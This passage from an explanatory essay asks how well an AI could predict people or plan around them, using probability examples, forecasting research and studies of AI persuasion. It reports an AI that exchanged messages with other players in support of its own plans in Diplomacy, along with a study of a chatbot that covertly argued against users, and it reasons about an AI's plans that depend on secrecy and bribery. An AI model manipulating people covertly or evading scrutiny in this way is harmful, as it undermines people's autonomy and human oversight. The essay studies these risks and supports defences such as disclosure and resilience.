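But more variables don't guarantee better predictions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, models that could use thousands of variables barely beat a model with four. Sotala's case is stronger for questions where people already know which causes matter but can't work out how they combine. AI systems have since matched superforecasters on questions about events a few months ahead, but haven't yet shown the large lead he thought possible.

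Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan covering every possibility, but he doesn't think a superintelligence would need to foresee everything. Expert players of most games can't work out a winning strategy before the first move either, yet they respond better than novices to whatever happens. The same applies to rare events. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001, but once they had happened, a good forecaster could say a lot about whether the United States would threaten the Taliban and whether the Taliban would give up Osama bin Laden.

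### Ten people who have to agree

Chaos makes it absurd to plan a long chain of events from one small act. AI Impacts describes a kind of story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice with the next person they meet, and the resulting events end in human extinction. Even a ten-step plan will usually fail if the planner can't change it along the way.

Suppose an AI planning a factory needs ten particular people to agree, including a landowner, a banker and a planning officer. It predicts that each of them will agree, and each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

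Now suppose the AI can go back once to anyone who refuses, perhaps with a better offer, and has the same 90% chance of agreement. Each person would have to refuse twice to block the plan, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The chance of getting all ten agreements rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the AI would have to go back to only about one person on average. To do as well without second attempts, it would have to be right about each person 99% of the time, which means cutting its error rate from 10% to 1%.

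| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ten people, each 90% likely to agree, one attempt each | 35% |
| The same, but each person is 95% likely to agree | 60% |
| The same, but each person is 99% likely to agree | 90% |
| 90% likely, with one independent second attempt each | 90% |
| 90% likely, with a second attempt, but half of refusals are final | 57% |
| 90% likely, with a second attempt, but one refusal in five ends the whole plan | 75% |
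| 60% likely, with up to five independent attempts each | 90% |

People who are much harder to predict can therefore be just as easy to plan around if the planner can keep trying. The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If the landowner refuses because she promised her father never to sell, asking again won't help.

A refusal can also do damage, because someone who turns down a bribe may report it and prevent a second attempt. An AI whose plans depended on secrecy would therefore need more accurate predictions than one that could ask openly.

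The ten people's decisions may also depend on one another. If they all agree whenever the economy is healthy and all refuse whenever it isn't, a plan that needs every one of them succeeds 90% of the time, far more often than if they decided independently. But a shared cause makes a plan with backups less reliable. Suppose a factory needs only one of three suppliers to deliver, and each has a 90% chance of delivering. If the suppliers are independent, all three will fail once in 1,000 times. If they all use the same port, strikes there could raise that to once in ten.

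The AI forecast for Alexander that colds were unlikely to halve by 2040 depended on a similar chain of steps. Scientists would have to overcome more than 200 viruses, companies would have to get products approved in time, and the public would have to use them against a mild illness. Multiplying the chances of these steps as if they were independent could make success look too unlikely, because a very effective product would probably get approved faster and attract more users.

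### Needing less prediction

Engineers usually control a machine by measuring what it is doing and correcting it, rather than by calculating everything it will do. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions daily as the uncertainty grew.

The same approach works for the town whose beach attendance became unpredictable after ten weeks. If the council counts the crowd each Sunday to within ten people, it can predict the next Sunday's attendance to within about 40, because the rule for attendance multiplies the counting error by at most four from one week to the next. The council can then book lifeguards on Monday.

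A planner can also hire more people than the plan needs. If the factory has to start with ten engineers and each candidate is 90% likely to turn up, hiring exactly ten gives a 35% chance of a full team. Hiring 11 raises the chance to 70%, and hiring 12 raises it to 89%. An aggregate prediction is enough here because the planner only needs to know roughly how many people will drop out, not which ones. This works because the engineers can replace one another, so it wouldn't help with a planning officer who is the only person with the power to approve the site.

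A firm can use incentives to change what people do instead of forecasting it. If a bonus raises each engineer's chance of staying from 90% to 97%, the chance that all ten stay rises from 35% to 74%. The firm needs to know that the bonus works, but not which engineers would have left without it.

Commitments give a planner time. If Maria's contract requires three months' notice, her manager can count on her until the end of March even if she resigns in January. He still can't predict her resignation, but he will know about it three months before it affects his project. Contracts depend on courts and on people's wish to keep their word, so they are less useful to a planner nobody trusts.

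All these methods need time, money or cooperation. A general may have only one chance to surprise an enemy, and a government in a fast-moving crisis may have to act before it learns how anyone has responded. Better predictions are most useful in such cases.

### If Maria gets a raise

Planners need forecasts that compare their options, but most tournaments don't score forecasts of that kind. Maria's manager, for example, wants to know how likely she is to resign if he offers her a raise and how likely if he doesn't. A *conditional forecast* gives the chance of an event if something else happens. A *causal forecast* estimates how much difference an action would make.

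The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose a firm has 100 unsettled engineers and 100 contented ones. A raise cuts the chance of resigning from 50% to 30% among the unsettled and from 10% to 5% among the contented. The firm gives raises mostly to people it fears losing, so 80 unsettled engineers and 20 contented ones get them.

Of the 100 engineers with a raise, 25 resign (24 unsettled and 1 contented). Of the 100 without one, 18 resign (10 unsettled and 8 contented). A forecaster would be correct to give engineers with raises a 25% chance of leaving and the others an 18% chance. But a manager who concluded that raises drive people away would be wrong, since a raise makes everyone more likely to stay.

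AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasting questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, and they sometimes seemed to misunderstand what a conditional question was. In 2026, experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and were preparing a better test. They thought AI was still behind the best human superforecasters on these questions, but would not guess whether it had passed the average intelligent person. Several forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

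Causal forecasts are harder to check, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. A prediction market can pay out if the economy shrinks after an election, but not on whether it would have shrunk if the other party had won. One way to approach a causal forecast is to ask an AI for conditional forecasts in many different circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something similar, but no study has shown how well it works.

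The institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to measure this skill. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can see both what happened and what would have happened if the decision had been different. Skill at predicting a game may not carry over to real economies.

Randomised experiments provide the same comparison for groups of real people, and Vivalt's tests give better evidence of AI's skill here. But no experiment can show what Maria does both with a raise and without one, so even a planner who knows the average effect of raises has to guess how far that average applies to her.

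### Changing people's minds

An AI that can't predict whether someone will cooperate might still be able to persuade them to. The board game Diplomacy was an early test of this. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so it is hard to win without allies. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI that scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. Each turn, Cicero predicted the other players' moves from the board and its conversations with them, chose its own moves, and wrote messages to support its plans. It could correct its predictions after every turn. Every player also had a known goal and a limited set of moves, which is rarely true of people outside the game.

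Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence would help much with manipulating people, and compared it to getting a dog to give up a bone. More recent experiments suggest they underestimated AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

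The AI could also change what people did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

These are average effects. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to groups of humans. If each opponent independently had a 48% chance of switching, a campaign that needed to win over any 40 of 100 opponents would succeed about 95% of the time, but one that needed to win over ten particular opponents would succeed about once in 1,500 attempts.

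The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A planner who needs someone's support next year would have to keep persuading them. Effects on opinions can be a poor guide to effects on actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that the two can be uncorrelated, although *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour.

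### Did knowing the person help?

The AI's advantage in these debates seems to have come mostly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were accurate.

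One possible explanation is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to include one that convinces a particular listener. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of convincing that listener, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one works is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. The persuader doesn't need to know which one. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this explanation but say their data can't distinguish it from others, such as people taking a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case.

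The experiments did not compare tailored arguments with untailored ones. Argyle and colleagues (2025) did, and found no evidence that targeting messages at individuals, or letting people discuss them with an AI, was much more persuasive than one generic message. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversation 41–52% more persuasive than a written message. The results may differ because of the models or the topics. Even where conversation helps, the AI may be responding to objections as they come up rather than predicting them from a profile.

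So the evidence that AI can persuade people is much better than the evidence that it does so by understanding each of them. This fits AI Impacts' view that manipulating someone by simulating their brain and testing messages on the simulation would be limited by chaos. The persuaders in these experiments did well without such simulations. But the experiments don't rule out gains from tailoring with much richer data, such as years of someone's private messages.

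Persuasion also depends on people taking part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 21 points.

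The comparison shows that influence in an experiment, where people sit through a conversation on a topic researchers chose, can greatly exceed influence in ordinary use. It doesn't show that secrecy made the arguments weaker, because the stealth chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and may have had far fewer chances to argue. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large effects in studies have appeared in the real world. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

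People can also resist persuasion better if they know a chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy issues. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade reduced its estimated effect by at least two points on every issue.

### How fast institutions can answer

A planner who relies on second attempts has to wait for the result of the first. If ten agreements take a day each, one extra attempt adds a day. If each step is a clinical trial, an extra attempt adds years, however quickly the AI can think of what to try next.

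In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but trials still have to show that the drugs are safe and effective. The researchers reject the view that a superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles. They also don't want to treat existing institutions as fixed, and ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make drug testing faster. An earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, predicted that transformative effects would take decades and that people and organisations would remain mainly in control.

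The view of Kapoor and colleagues resembles Barak and Edelman's in one respect. Kapoor's group sees a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones, and reports that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. Running a country or a company is mostly open-ended work, and the results take years to appear.

Institutional delays might be shorter than this suggests. A company that profits from letting an AI make its decisions can do so without waiting for a change in the law, and its competitors may feel they have to follow. Slow institutions can also delay the people trying to stop a harmful plan. Kapoor and colleagues make a good case that these delays exist, but don't measure how long the delays will last once governments and firms have strong reasons to shorten them.

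They want societies to put more effort into resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience also reduces people's need for prediction. A hospital with a spare generator and paper copies of its records can keep treating patients through a cyberattack that nobody foresaw.
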